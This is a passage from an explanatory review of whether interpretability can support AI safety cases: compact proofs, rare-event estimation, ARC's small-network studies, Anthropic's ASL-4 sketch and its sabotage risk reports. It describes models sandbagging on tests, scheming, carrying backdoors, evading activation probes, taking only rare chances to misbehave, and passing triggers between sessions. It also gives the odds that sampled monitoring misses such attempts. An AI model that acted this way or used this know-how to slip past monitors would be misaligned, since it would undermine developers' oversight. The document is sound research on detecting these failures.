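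Bounds of the same type also tended to be tighter for models that fitted the researchers' description more closely, so the researchers can use the bounds to score an explanation without relying on a sample of inputs. This test is also harder to pass by accident than the ones Drori's nonsensical circuits passed, because pessimal ablation doesn't leave the rest of the network at a convenient value.

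The theorems bound average accuracy when every input is equally likely. A bound of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, though the true number is around 13,000. A claim about each input in a stated set would also hold against an attacker who searches for failures. The cubic proof establishes some claims of this kind, because it certifies particular sequences before counting them. To use them, a developer would have to describe the certified set and keep the model from receiving any other input.

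Later work used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied networks that had learned group operations, a family of tasks that includes clock addition and combining rotations. The teams' explanations both looked valid but contradicted each other. Wilson Wu and other researchers examined the conflict in 2024 and showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising partly because they account for both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

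### Errors that compound

Gross and colleagues had much more trouble simplifying several matrices in a row. Three matrices largely determine how much the head attends to each number. Their product is very close to a simple pattern, so the researchers replaced each matrix with a simple approximation. Each replacement left a small error. But when the researchers allowed for the worst way those errors could combine, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so they could prove nothing useful about accuracy.

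They call such errors *structureless*, meaning that the errors look like noise and have no pattern that a proof could use. In practice, the errors mostly cancel. The researchers could confirm this by multiplying out the matrices, but they were trying to avoid those operations. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how a worst-case error grows. Let εₗ be the limit on the error after layer l, K the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a difference between two activations, and δ the new error that each layer adds. Then

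εₗ ≤ K × εₗ₋₁ + δ.

If each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds another 0.01, the upper bound on the error is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,000 after twenty. The real error might stay near 0.01 throughout, but proving this requires ruling out the doubling.

The same paper also tries to avoid the need to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. It describes a procedure for turning any *crosscoder* into a proof. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Their bounds were vacuous for the whole model, though not for a single feed-forward layer.

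Some of the error arose because several features often affect the same neuron at once. The researchers reduced this overlap by penalising it while they trained the crosscoder. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, they preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. This is progress on one of the error terms, but the total error is still too large. The procedure is also meant only to prove that a model performs well on its training data, so even a tight bound would not cover unfamiliar prompts.

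### Models simple enough for an exact worst case

For some other kinds of model, a developer can calculate the worst case directly. In 2022, Wei, Nair and colleagues, in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed comparing a model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already trust, such as an established credit score. They look for the *maximum deviation*,

max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C,

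where D measures how far apart the two outputs are. C is meant to contain every input the model could conceivably receive, however improbable. The result is therefore an all-input claim that f never differs from f₀ by more than this amount anywhere in C.

A *decision tree* sorts inputs into groups with a series of tests and gives the same output to everything in a group. If one tree has 200 groups and the reference tree has 50, a computer can find the maximum deviation with at most 10,000 comparisons, even if C contains infinitely many inputs. An *additive* model adds up a contribution from each feature. With 20 features that can each take 100 values, there are 10⁴⁰ possible inputs but only 2,000 contributions. If the reference is a constant and any combination of values can occur, a developer can find the maximum deviation by adding up the largest contribution from each feature to get the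 highest output, and the smallest to get the lowest, then comparing both with the constant.

Taking the worst case of each part separately made the sub-cubic proof loose, but it gives the exact answer for an additive model. Each contribution in an additive model depends on its own feature, so all the worst cases can happen together. In a transformer, the parts depend on the same input, and most of the difficulty is working out which combinations are possible.

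For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues could only bound the maximum deviation from the reference model. For neural networks, they offer a general-purpose search that treats the model as a black box, and they leave tailored methods to future work. They warn that a large deviation may be harmless, because the new model may have learned something the reference did not capture, and they recommend investigating the inputs that cause it. It is unclear what the reference would be for a general-purpose language model.

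### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around structureless errors might be to estimate the typical case instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, has been trying to make this rigorous. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the basic idea, which is to start by assuming that quantities are unrelated and revise the estimate whenever a researcher finds structure that connects them.

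Here is an example with invented numbers. A model produces a harmful output only when two internal signals are both above a threshold. In 100,000 sampled inputs, each signal crosses its threshold 100 times, but they never do so together. The 3/n rule puts the rate of harmful outputs below about three in 100,000. If the signals are independent, the estimate is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The researcher then studies the weights and discovers that neither signal can cross its threshold unless the input contains computer code, which 10% of inputs do. Each signal must therefore cross on 1% of the inputs with code. She now assumes independence only among those inputs and gets

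0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

which is ten times higher. If she had found that one signal requires code and the other requires its absence, the estimate would have been zero.

Such an estimate can be far more precise than the sample alone would allow, but it is not a bound. Structure that nobody has noticed could make it too high or too low, which is a serious weakness if the worry is that a model has a hidden circuit.

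An advantage of estimating the probability of a harmful output is that nobody has to find an input that causes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates this with SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Treating the output as random gives any chosen string an estimated probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, even though nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. A good estimator might similarly give a small but nonzero probability to Christiano's hidden trigger, the factors of a huge number, without anyone knowing the factors.

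### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a model ranks a given token as its top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of inputs, such as random English words, fragments of Python code and strings of hexadecimal digits. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens whose probability of being ranked first was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They got reference values for these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs. A token with a probability of one in a billion would be ranked first only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.

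Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other searches possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

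The main alternative, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records activations near the end of the model and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent, so it pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. The remaining method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

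Both kinds of importance sampling were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, which was more accurate than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely more accurate than guessing the same probability for every token. The version of importance sampling that looks for combinations did better on the larger models, probably because their behaviour depends more on how tokens interact.

This result is disappointing for anyone who wants to use a model's internals instead of searching for triggers. Importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that produce the rare output, so it could miss a trigger for the same reason human testers would. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach because it doesn't need such inputs. A developer could use it to train a model to lower its estimated probability of a harmful output, even if nobody had ever seen the model produce one.

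The researchers acknowledge that the setting is artificial. Every token in an input is independent of the others, so the English inputs are jumbles of words. The rare outputs are single tokens, which a developer could filter out. A dangerous plan would involve a long sequence of outputs and perhaps actions outside the conversation.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same problem with models of the same three depths. They found fault with how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the score was

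p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4 (lower is better). An estimate of zero has no score, and importance sampling often returns zero when its search fails. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

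They also proposed an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an activation has a one in ten chance of passing each of six successive thresholds, given that it passed the one before, it has a one in a million chance of passing them all. The estimator searches among activations instead of texts. It doesn't assume that parts of the activation are independent, but it relies on a fitted description of which activations are typical, so any errors in that description carry over to the estimate.

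When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer writing a safety case would usually prefer overestimates, but she would still need to know how large they were, since an estimator that was always too high would not help her tell safe models from unsafe ones.

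### Networks with a few hundred parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. It is an unusually direct test of how far researchers have come in fully understanding networks. ARC judges an explanation of a network by whether it leads to a good *mechanistic estimate* of the network's accuracy, meaning one deduced from the weights instead of averaged over test runs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing.

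ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, *surprise accounting*, which compares the bits of coincidence that an explanation leaves unexplained with the bits of selection that training put into the model. For a network with 10 parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers, ARC's explanation relies on about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of parameters, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in about 2,000. ARC thinks training plausibly had to provide about that many bits of selection. The explanation correctly gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, which would take tens of thousands of samples to measure.

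The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432. This network reads ten numbers one at a time, updating 16 neurons at each step, and finds the second-largest number 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. ARC used the idea to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and nobody has matched them to parts of the handmade network. ARC can't estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as it can by sampling, and says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

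ARC argues that researchers who hope to understand language models fully should first be able to understand networks this small, since language models can easily perform the same tasks. That seems right for anyone who needs an account of every weight. But difficulty may not rise steadily with size. A tiny network has to fit its whole method into a few neurons, while a large one might have room to keep the steps separate, as the weight-sparse transformers do. Even so, a billion-parameter model is more than two million times larger than the network ARC could not fully explain.

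### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has since concentrated on a conjecture it calls the *matching sampling principle*: for any kind of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that, given suitable advice about the network's structure, does at least as well on average as sampling with the same computing budget. The clearest success so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). MLPs are networks made only of feed-forward layers, and the ones in this paper had random, untrained weights.

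If a single neuron's input x follows a standard normal distribution and its output is max(0, x), its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate made by averaging its outputs on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

For a whole network, the researchers start from the distribution of inputs and approximate the distribution of activations one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. They describe each distribution by its averages and by how its values vary together. When they need more precision, they add higher-order *cumulants*, which measure departures from a bell curve. These departures are small in wide random networks, so a few cumulants are usually enough.

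Wu and colleagues proved that for wide enough networks of fixed depth, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a strict enough accuracy target. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because its code was unoptimised. It was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

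The result depends on the weights being random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures important, and the current method could not identify which ones to track. ARC compares random networks to the first step in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, to be much harder. The method also scales less well with depth than sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. ARC has also announced a contest, with prizes of at least $100,000, to improve the estimates for random networks.

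### From these models to frontier models

A frontier developer could not use any of these methods today to support a claim about every prompt. Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for a trained transformer, but the model had only one layer and its task had a known right answer. The attempt to extend compact proofs to a small language model gave a vacuous bound for the model as a whole. Such a proof may still be possible, since the researchers have tried only a few ways of controlling the errors. But worst-case errors already compounded within the single attention head of a one-layer model, and frontier models have many heads across many layers.

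Rare-event estimates require less of a network, and in principle they could still support a claim about every input. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive after release. If the total probability of harm under that distribution is lower than the probability of the least likely prompt, no prompt can cause harm. But if all ten-token prompts were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, far below the 10⁻⁹ reached in the language model experiments, and real prompts are often thousands of tokens long. The developer would also need a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, since an estimate could easily miss one harmful prompt in 10⁴⁷.

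A less ambitious use is to show that a harmful output is too rare to expect even once in the model's lifetime. To do this, the developer needs a precise test for harm. Wu and Hilton propose asking a second language model to judge each output, which would make the event well defined but carry over the judge's mistakes. Nobody has yet tried their estimators on such an event in a large model, or on a model organism with a hidden trigger.

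ARC's longer-term plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Like any signal that developers optimise against, the estimate might become less reliable during training. Wu and colleagues describe one training experiment, in which they taught a small network to imitate a random one using only a mechanistic estimate. This method worked no better than ordinary training. The experiment shows that an estimate can guide training, but it didn't test whether a model could learn to make such an estimate misleading.

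The strongest evidence for ARC's approach therefore comes from untrained networks with random weights. A circuit for deceiving developers would come from training, and would depend on the kind of structure that the method for random networks leaves out.

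## How an interpretability safety case would work, step by step

The fullest published plan for a safety case built on interpretability is the first of the three arguments in Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). It is written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer whose experiments have all gone well. Anthropic published it to get feedback and help set research priorities, without committing to any of it. Roger Grosse, who wrote the sketches, gives his own views rather than the company's, and he thinks that none of the three arguments fully succeeds. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that work on real deployments later exposed constraints that such hypothetical exercises had missed.

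### The threats

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale on which Anthropic ranked models by how dangerous their abilities might be. It had not yet defined level 4 when the sketches appeared. The imaginary developer can't rule out that her model is able to cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, so she can no longer argue from inability. She also can't rule out that it is able to sabotage her attempts to keep it safe. Grosse considers three kinds of sabotage:

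- The model could harm the organisation that uses it over many separate interactions, for example by putting subtle security holes in software or writing misleading summaries of experiments.
- It could hide its abilities or motives until after release. Deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities is called *sandbagging*.
- It could undermine oversight when the developer uses it to score tests or monitor other models.

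Ordinary tests don't solve this problem, because the model might sabotage those too. The developer therefore tries to show that the model can't carry out sabotage without its activations triggering an alarm, and that it can't behave differently during tests without her finding out.

### Choosing the features and watching them

The developer first trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model. She then lists human concepts that relate to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and looks for the features that represent them. A weaker language model proposes a label for every feature. It must be weak enough to raise no concern in the sabotage tests, because a more capable model might mislabel features on purpose. The developer also prompts or steers the main model to misbehave and records which features activate.

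People then examine and sort the candidates by hand. Features of *moderate concern*, such as deception, may activate without much harm, but frequent activation could indicate a problem. Features of *high concern*, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in harmless use that a single activation justifies ending the session.

When the model is in use, the software alerts the user if a feature of moderate concern activates and ends the session if a feature of high concern does. Researchers then read the transcript, if they are allowed to, and work out what happened. If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. If the developer catches the model attempting something extremely harmful, the developer also stops using closely related models and tells the public.

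Grosse words the main claim as if it covered every input, saying the model "will be unable" to commit these kinds of sabotage without triggering the monitor. The weaker supporting claim is that the monitor will detect, with high probability, any worrying pattern of reasoning that occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome. This has the form of an audit claim, except that the audit continues while people use the model. The developer also needs the distributional claim that features of high concern almost never activate in harmless sessions.

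She promises not to use any of these features in training, because optimising against a signal can make it unreliable. The promise concerns her own conduct rather than the model's behaviour on any set of inputs, and a reviewer could check it against the training records. But she also infers that the model won't evade the monitor, which depends on what the model can do. She considers it implausible that a model could work out how to manipulate its own activations without any training signal.

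A real safety case would need evidence for that. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) suggest suitable tests in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, where *scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. One test is to describe a probe to the model in detail, ask the model to do an unrelated task without triggering it, and measure how much the probe's accuracy falls. Another is to train the model to evade one probe, perhaps for thoughts about the Golden Gate Bridge, and then see whether it can evade a probe for scheming that it was not trained to evade.

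### Convincing the model that nobody is watching

To deal with sandbagging, the developer looks for *truth features*, which seem to track whether the model treats a statement as true. She runs each test twice. One version starts with the statement that this is a test before release, and the other with the statement that this is an unmonitored conversation with a real person. Both times, she steers the truth features so that the model acts as though the opening statement were true.

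A sandbagging model should do better when it believes nobody is testing it. If it scored 40% on a test of hacking skills when it believed it was being tested and 70% when it didn't, the developer would know that the lower score was misleading. In the sketch, the model scores no higher when it believes it is unmonitored. It also never misbehaves in honeypots that it believes are real, and the features of concern activate about equally in both conditions.

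The audit claim for each test is that if the model were adjusting its behaviour to suit the situation, the experiment would probably reveal it. This claim doesn't cover situations unlike those tested. The steering could also fail because, as Grosse points out, it may push the activations into such unusual patterns that the model notices something odd or behaves abnormally. Researchers might also never find a feature close enough to belief to steer with.

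Even a model that is completely convinced a honeypot is real may not misbehave in it. Balesni and colleagues describe a "rare failure" strategy, in which a model takes only one in 10,000 good opportunities to misbehave. A developer who ran 1,000 perfectly realistic honeypots would have less than a 10% chance of catching it even once. If the model met a million such opportunities in use, it would take about 100 of them. A monitor that could detect the strategy itself, not just the rare misbehaviour, would be much more useful here than additional honeypots.

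### Four checks on the method

So far the developer has only assumed that her features work. Grosse proposes four ways to check.

She first tests the features on three model organisms that represent the most plausible forms of misalignment. If her features keep their meaning through the later stages of training, she can learn them once on the original model and apply them to all three organisms. Otherwise she has to repeat the whole procedure for each organism, without using information about how her colleagues trained it. Either way, some features of concern should activate every time an organism misbehaves and stay inactive when it behaves well. Switching them off should also stop the misbehaviour, which would show that they help cause it.

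This is limited evidence for an audit claim. Catching three flawed models out of three shows with 95% confidence only that p is at least 37%. Each organism may misbehave thousands of times, but the developer still has examples of only three flaws.

Next, the developer addresses features that the autoencoder never learned. She measures how many training examples it takes to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular context. She also measures how many times a feature must appear before the autoencoder learns it. She then trains the autoencoder on enough of the model's original training data to pick up any feature that a backdoor would involve.

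Suppose a backdoor requires at least 1,000 examples and the autoencoder needs 200 examples of a feature to learn it. A random 20% of the data would contain about 200 of the backdoor examples on average, so it would have enough only about half the time. With 25% of the data, the average rises to 250, and the chance of getting at least 200 is above 99.9%. But if the autoencoder needed 2,000 examples, even the 1,000 in the full dataset would be too few.

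In Grosse's sketch, the developer expects deliberately designed backdoors to need fewer examples than natural misalignment, so a sample large enough for backdoors should also be large enough for natural flaws. This is as close as the sketch comes to Olah's complete list of features. But the argument is still distributional, because it relies on how often the relevant feature occurs in the training data. It also has a gap if the misalignment comes from a later stage of training, such as practice on tasks with rewards, because counting examples in the original text wouldn't reveal how often the feature occurs in that later stage.

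The developer checks the truth features in situations similar to her tests and honeypots. She observes when the features activate, and changes them to see whether the model behaves as it would if its beliefs had changed. The result is a distributional claim, because it carries over to the tests and honeypots only to the extent that the situations are similar.

Finally, a red team and a blue team test the entire method in a game. The red team builds models that misbehave in a specific context, and the blue team runs the developer's procedure on them. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team is watching. In the sketch, the blue team catches every flawed model, either before its simulated release or while it is misbehaving. This test is again evidence for an audit claim, and Grosse says the safety case ultimately rests on it.

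The red team has to explain how each flaw could arise in real training, for instance through data tampering. It therefore can't plant an arbitrary trigger, such as the factors of a huge number in Christiano's example, without a plausible explanation of how it got there. A claim about all inputs would have to cover that trigger even without such an explanation.

### A limit on probability

Grosse says explicitly that the case doesn't assume the developer's features are real parts of the model's computation, or even that the model reasons with a discrete set of features. A "harmful plan" feature only has to activate when the model plans harm. Reconstruction error and interference weights, which are serious obstacles to a proof, matter here only if they prevent that activation. Grosse concedes, however, that the method probably won't work well in practice unless consistent features or circuits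 explain most of the model's reasoning.

The conclusion isn't a proof either. Grosse thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and would ideally like an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. He doesn't suggest a number. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% over the period of deployment as an example of an acceptable limit, and Balesni and colleagues show how a developer might break such a probability down:

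P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(catastrophe | will scheme).

They warn that any numbers put into this formula today would very likely be miscalibrated, but the formula helps show how good the interpretability work would have to be. Suppose the model can certainly scheme, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will. Her audit catches a scheming model with probability p, and any scheming model it misses will cause a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.1 × (1 − p), so p must be at least 99% to keep that probability to 0.1%. By the 3/n rule, she would have to catch about 300 flawed models without a miss to support that value of p. If only one in ten missed models would cause a catastrophe, p could be as low as 90%, and about 30 catches without a miss would be enough.

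Building 30 or 300 model organisms would be a lot of work, but it would be harder to tell whether those flawed models resemble the one she is worried about.

### Where the case could fail, and whether a proof would help

Grosse lists many weaknesses in the sketch. A result that held for every input would repair some of them and do nothing for others.

A feature for harmful plans is likely to activate when the model writes about a fictional villain such as Voldemort, and this may be hard to distinguish from the model considering a harmful plan of its own. The rule about withdrawing the model allows very few such false alarms. Suppose people use the model for a billion sessions, and "a handful" means five. False alarms must then occur in at most five sessions per billion, and the developer would need 600 million harmless test sessions without an alarm to demonstrate this.

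Nobody could prove that this feature never activates, because it should activate on some inputs. A result about its connections would be more useful, such as a proof that it can affect what a character says in a story but never what the model does to a company's computers. Grosse raises the related possibility that whether a feature is dangerous depends on the circuit it takes part in. Before proving anything like this, someone would have to define precisely how stories differ from computer commands, since the model produces both as text.

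An all-input result would help most with missing features. If researchers could prove a limit on what the parts of the model outside their dictionary can do on any input, they wouldn't need to estimate how often a backdoor appears in the training data. Grosse admits that the sample-size experiments may not produce usable numbers, or may require an unreasonable number of samples or features. But the proofs attempted so far for language models have failed to limit what those parts outside the dictionary can do.

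Features may also drift during a long session. A model can learn from what it reads, and its representations could change so much that it reasons strategically in a way the original features don't detect. A proof would solve this only if it covered full-length sessions, which would make the set of inputs enormously larger. The developer could instead get more evidence about p for this kind of flaw by testing model organisms that misbehave only late in a long session.

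The model organisms may be unrepresentative. Real misalignment could arise through a mechanism that nobody thought to imitate, in which case a perfect record against the organisms would be much less reassuring. More testing can't remove this doubt, since researchers have to think of each new organism too. An all-input claim about the released model would avoid the problem, because the developer would no longer need organisms to estimate p. She would still have to define the behaviour that the proof excluded, and the definition might miss a harm that nobody had thought of.

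It is also unclear what counts as winning the red-team game. Suppose the red team wins a round, then the blue team improves its methods and wins every round after that. Grosse worries that the blue team may have become good at catching only this particular collection of organisms. A procedure that catches 86% of flawed models has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. If the blue team can start again after each failure, and its changes don't improve the catch rate, it has about a 40% chance of catching 20 in a row at least once in ten attempts. Reviewers would need to know about the failed attempts, and it would be better to set the pass mark before the first attempt. A proof would avoid this problem for whatever behaviour it covers, because it wouldn't depend on a record of wins and losses.

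### Interpretability in other proposals

Clymer and colleagues treat interpretability as one of many possible sources of evidence that a model can be trusted. They rate each type of argument by how soon developers could use it, how convincing it could become, and how well it would work for much more capable models. Three of their ratings bear directly on the choice between proofs and audits:

| Argument that a model is trustworthy | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
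|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Formal proof | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Testbeds | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

Clymer and colleagues' interpretability argument resembles Anthropic's steering experiment. Researchers would look for activations that represent the model's belief about whether it can safely misbehave, and amplify them. If the model then behaves badly, it has probably been faking good behaviour. If it doesn't, the researchers may have missed the relevant reasoning because their tools weren't fine-grained enough. Clymer and colleagues also know of no property that, if formally proved, would be enough to show a model is trustworthy.

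A *testbed* is a problem that evaluators set to test whether a developer's methods work. In one example, evaluators train one model to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and another to behave well on all inputs. The developer has to tell which is which from their internals, using only inputs on which the two behave identically. A developer who guessed would get one pair right half the time, but ten pairs in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. This is a cleaner test of interpretability than the red-team game, because the developer can't tell the models apart by reading their outputs. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has since built several of its own safety case sketches from the types of argument that Clymer and colleagues described.

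Balesni and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, give interpretability a supporting role. They say a safety case can't yet rest mainly on the claim that a model has good goals, because there is little agreement on whether or how anyone can argue for that. Developers can read the model's chain of thought for signs that it is faking good behaviour, and would need probes only once the model could hide or disguise its reasoning.

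Building such a probe is difficult because nobody has reliable examples of a model scheming. Researchers could train a model to scheme and look for what changed in its activations, but if it had already been scheming, the change would reflect something other than scheming. They could also compare the model's activations when it reads about people or AI systems scheming with its activations when it reads about honest behaviour. This works only if the model represents its own scheming the same way it represents scheming it reads about, which is the Voldemort problem. Balesni and colleagues suggest first testing the method on other hidden behaviours in model organisms.

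Google DeepMind's proposal most clearly includes a claim about all inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of safety case based on "understanding", in which developers analyse a model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, without checking every input. Shah and colleagues say they are far from being able to write one, though advances in interpretability could make it possible in principle. They also caution that interpretability researchers who call a conclusion general usually mean that it holds across the training distribution, not on every possible input.

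Elsewhere in the proposal, interpretability helps other safety measures work better, for instance by checking whether a model's explanation of an answer matches its internal reasoning. Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and their co-authors guessed that the most valuable interpretability work would justify high confidence, because a developer could use it to decide whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its pragmatic turn eight months after the proposal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had already set the field the more practical goal of finding and fixing flaws in AI systems better than methods based only on behaviour can.

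Shah and colleagues thought developers could still argue from inability for models available in 2025, though perhaps not for much longer. Google DeepMind published such a safety case, arguing that its models were not capable of scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found new problems with the safety case that affect its scope and how far decision-makers can apply it.

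## What developers' published risk reports take from interpretability

A year after publishing its sketch about an imaginary developer, Anthropic tried to write a similar argument about a real model. Its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. According to Bowman, a co-author, it was the first safety case from a leading developer to address this kind of misalignment.

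Anthropic has since published more risk reports. For each new model, it has also published a *system card*, a document describing how the company tested the model. Interpretability played almost no part in these documents at first, but it now regularly plays a supporting role.

### An argument without interpretability

The pilot report did not use tools that look inside the model "in any significant way". It argued instead that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. In one test, the model had to carry out a harmful task secretly while it worked on an innocent one. When it could write out its reasoning, it always mentioned the secret task.

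Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 might be pretending to be unreliable. Earlier models with similar designs had been unreliable, and performance had improved gradually. If Opus 4 were faking, models would have had to change very quickly from truly unreliable to reliable and able to hide it. Without this history, Anthropic would have hoped to rely more on evidence from the model's internals. It also expected interpretability to provide stronger assurance in future, when models might be better at deliberately undermining their evaluations.

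### Supporting evidence for Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, when Anthropic wrote its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks investigating the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. The model's system card lists sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (the kind of circuit diagram that Ameisen and colleagues developed) and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

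Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that this investigation would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in many different contexts. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers hadn't studied. These are audit claims about two kinds of flaw. They imply a fairly high probability of detection for the first kind and a low one for the second, but Anthropic gives no figure for either.

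Interpretability also helped Anthropic defend its behavioural tests. The researchers used steering to suppress features that might lead the model to believe it was being tested, much as the 2024 sketch proposed. They ran most of the tests the argument relied on both with and without steering. They also made the tests more realistic with the instructions and tools that Anthropic's staff use, and collected evidence from early use of the model inside and outside the company. Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model behaving differently in tests was "adequately managed at the current level of capability".

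Anthropic doesn't think it understands the model's internals well enough to reach a definitive conclusion from them alone. It compares its position to that of neuroscientists, who can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive. The report therefore combines interpretability work with evidence about the model's training, abilities and similarity to earlier models.

### Planning for failures that nobody has found

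Anthropic does not claim that Opus 4.6 will behave well on every input. It knows of no way to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in situations it hasn't tested, and it expects backdoors planted through poisoned training data to be especially hard to catch. Its risk report assumes that the model may have rare flaws of this kind, including in settings that matter for catastrophic risk.

Anthropic then argues that a rare flaw probably wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose something unusual in a prompt makes the model malicious during one coding session. The model probably couldn't do catastrophic damage in that session, so it would have to pass its plan, or the text that triggered the change, to other sessions. It could do this through shared code or messages, but people and automatic monitors can read both. If the text reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, someone would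 probably notice it before the damage became irreversible.

If this argument works, a safety case does not need a claim about how the model behaves on every input. The developer would instead need to show that people can detect and stop a failure before it becomes a catastrophe. This is a practical answer to Hubinger's worry about the unexplained 5% of a model, but whether it works depends on how good the monitoring is and how capable the model is.

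At the time, Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered at least 10% of the prompts that most employees sent through its coding tool. If the monitor samples exactly 10% at random and detects every sabotage attempt in its sample, the probability that it misses all of k attempts is 0.9ᵏ, which is 90% for one attempt, about 10% for 22 and about 1% for 44. Such sampling is good at catching a model that makes many attempts, but would usually miss a single decisive act. For single acts, Anthropic relies more on other barriers and on its view that Opus 4.6 would struggle to complete a series of subtle and difficult steps.

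Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors didn't cover every internal use and that it didn't monitor for sabotage by models that outside customers were using. It also acknowledges that a skilled attacker who poisoned the training data might include detailed instructions for getting around the safeguards. Anthropic tested the "rare failure" strategy that Balesni and colleagues described, but put little trust in the results because it concluded that the test hadn't brought out the model's full ability.

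### Later models

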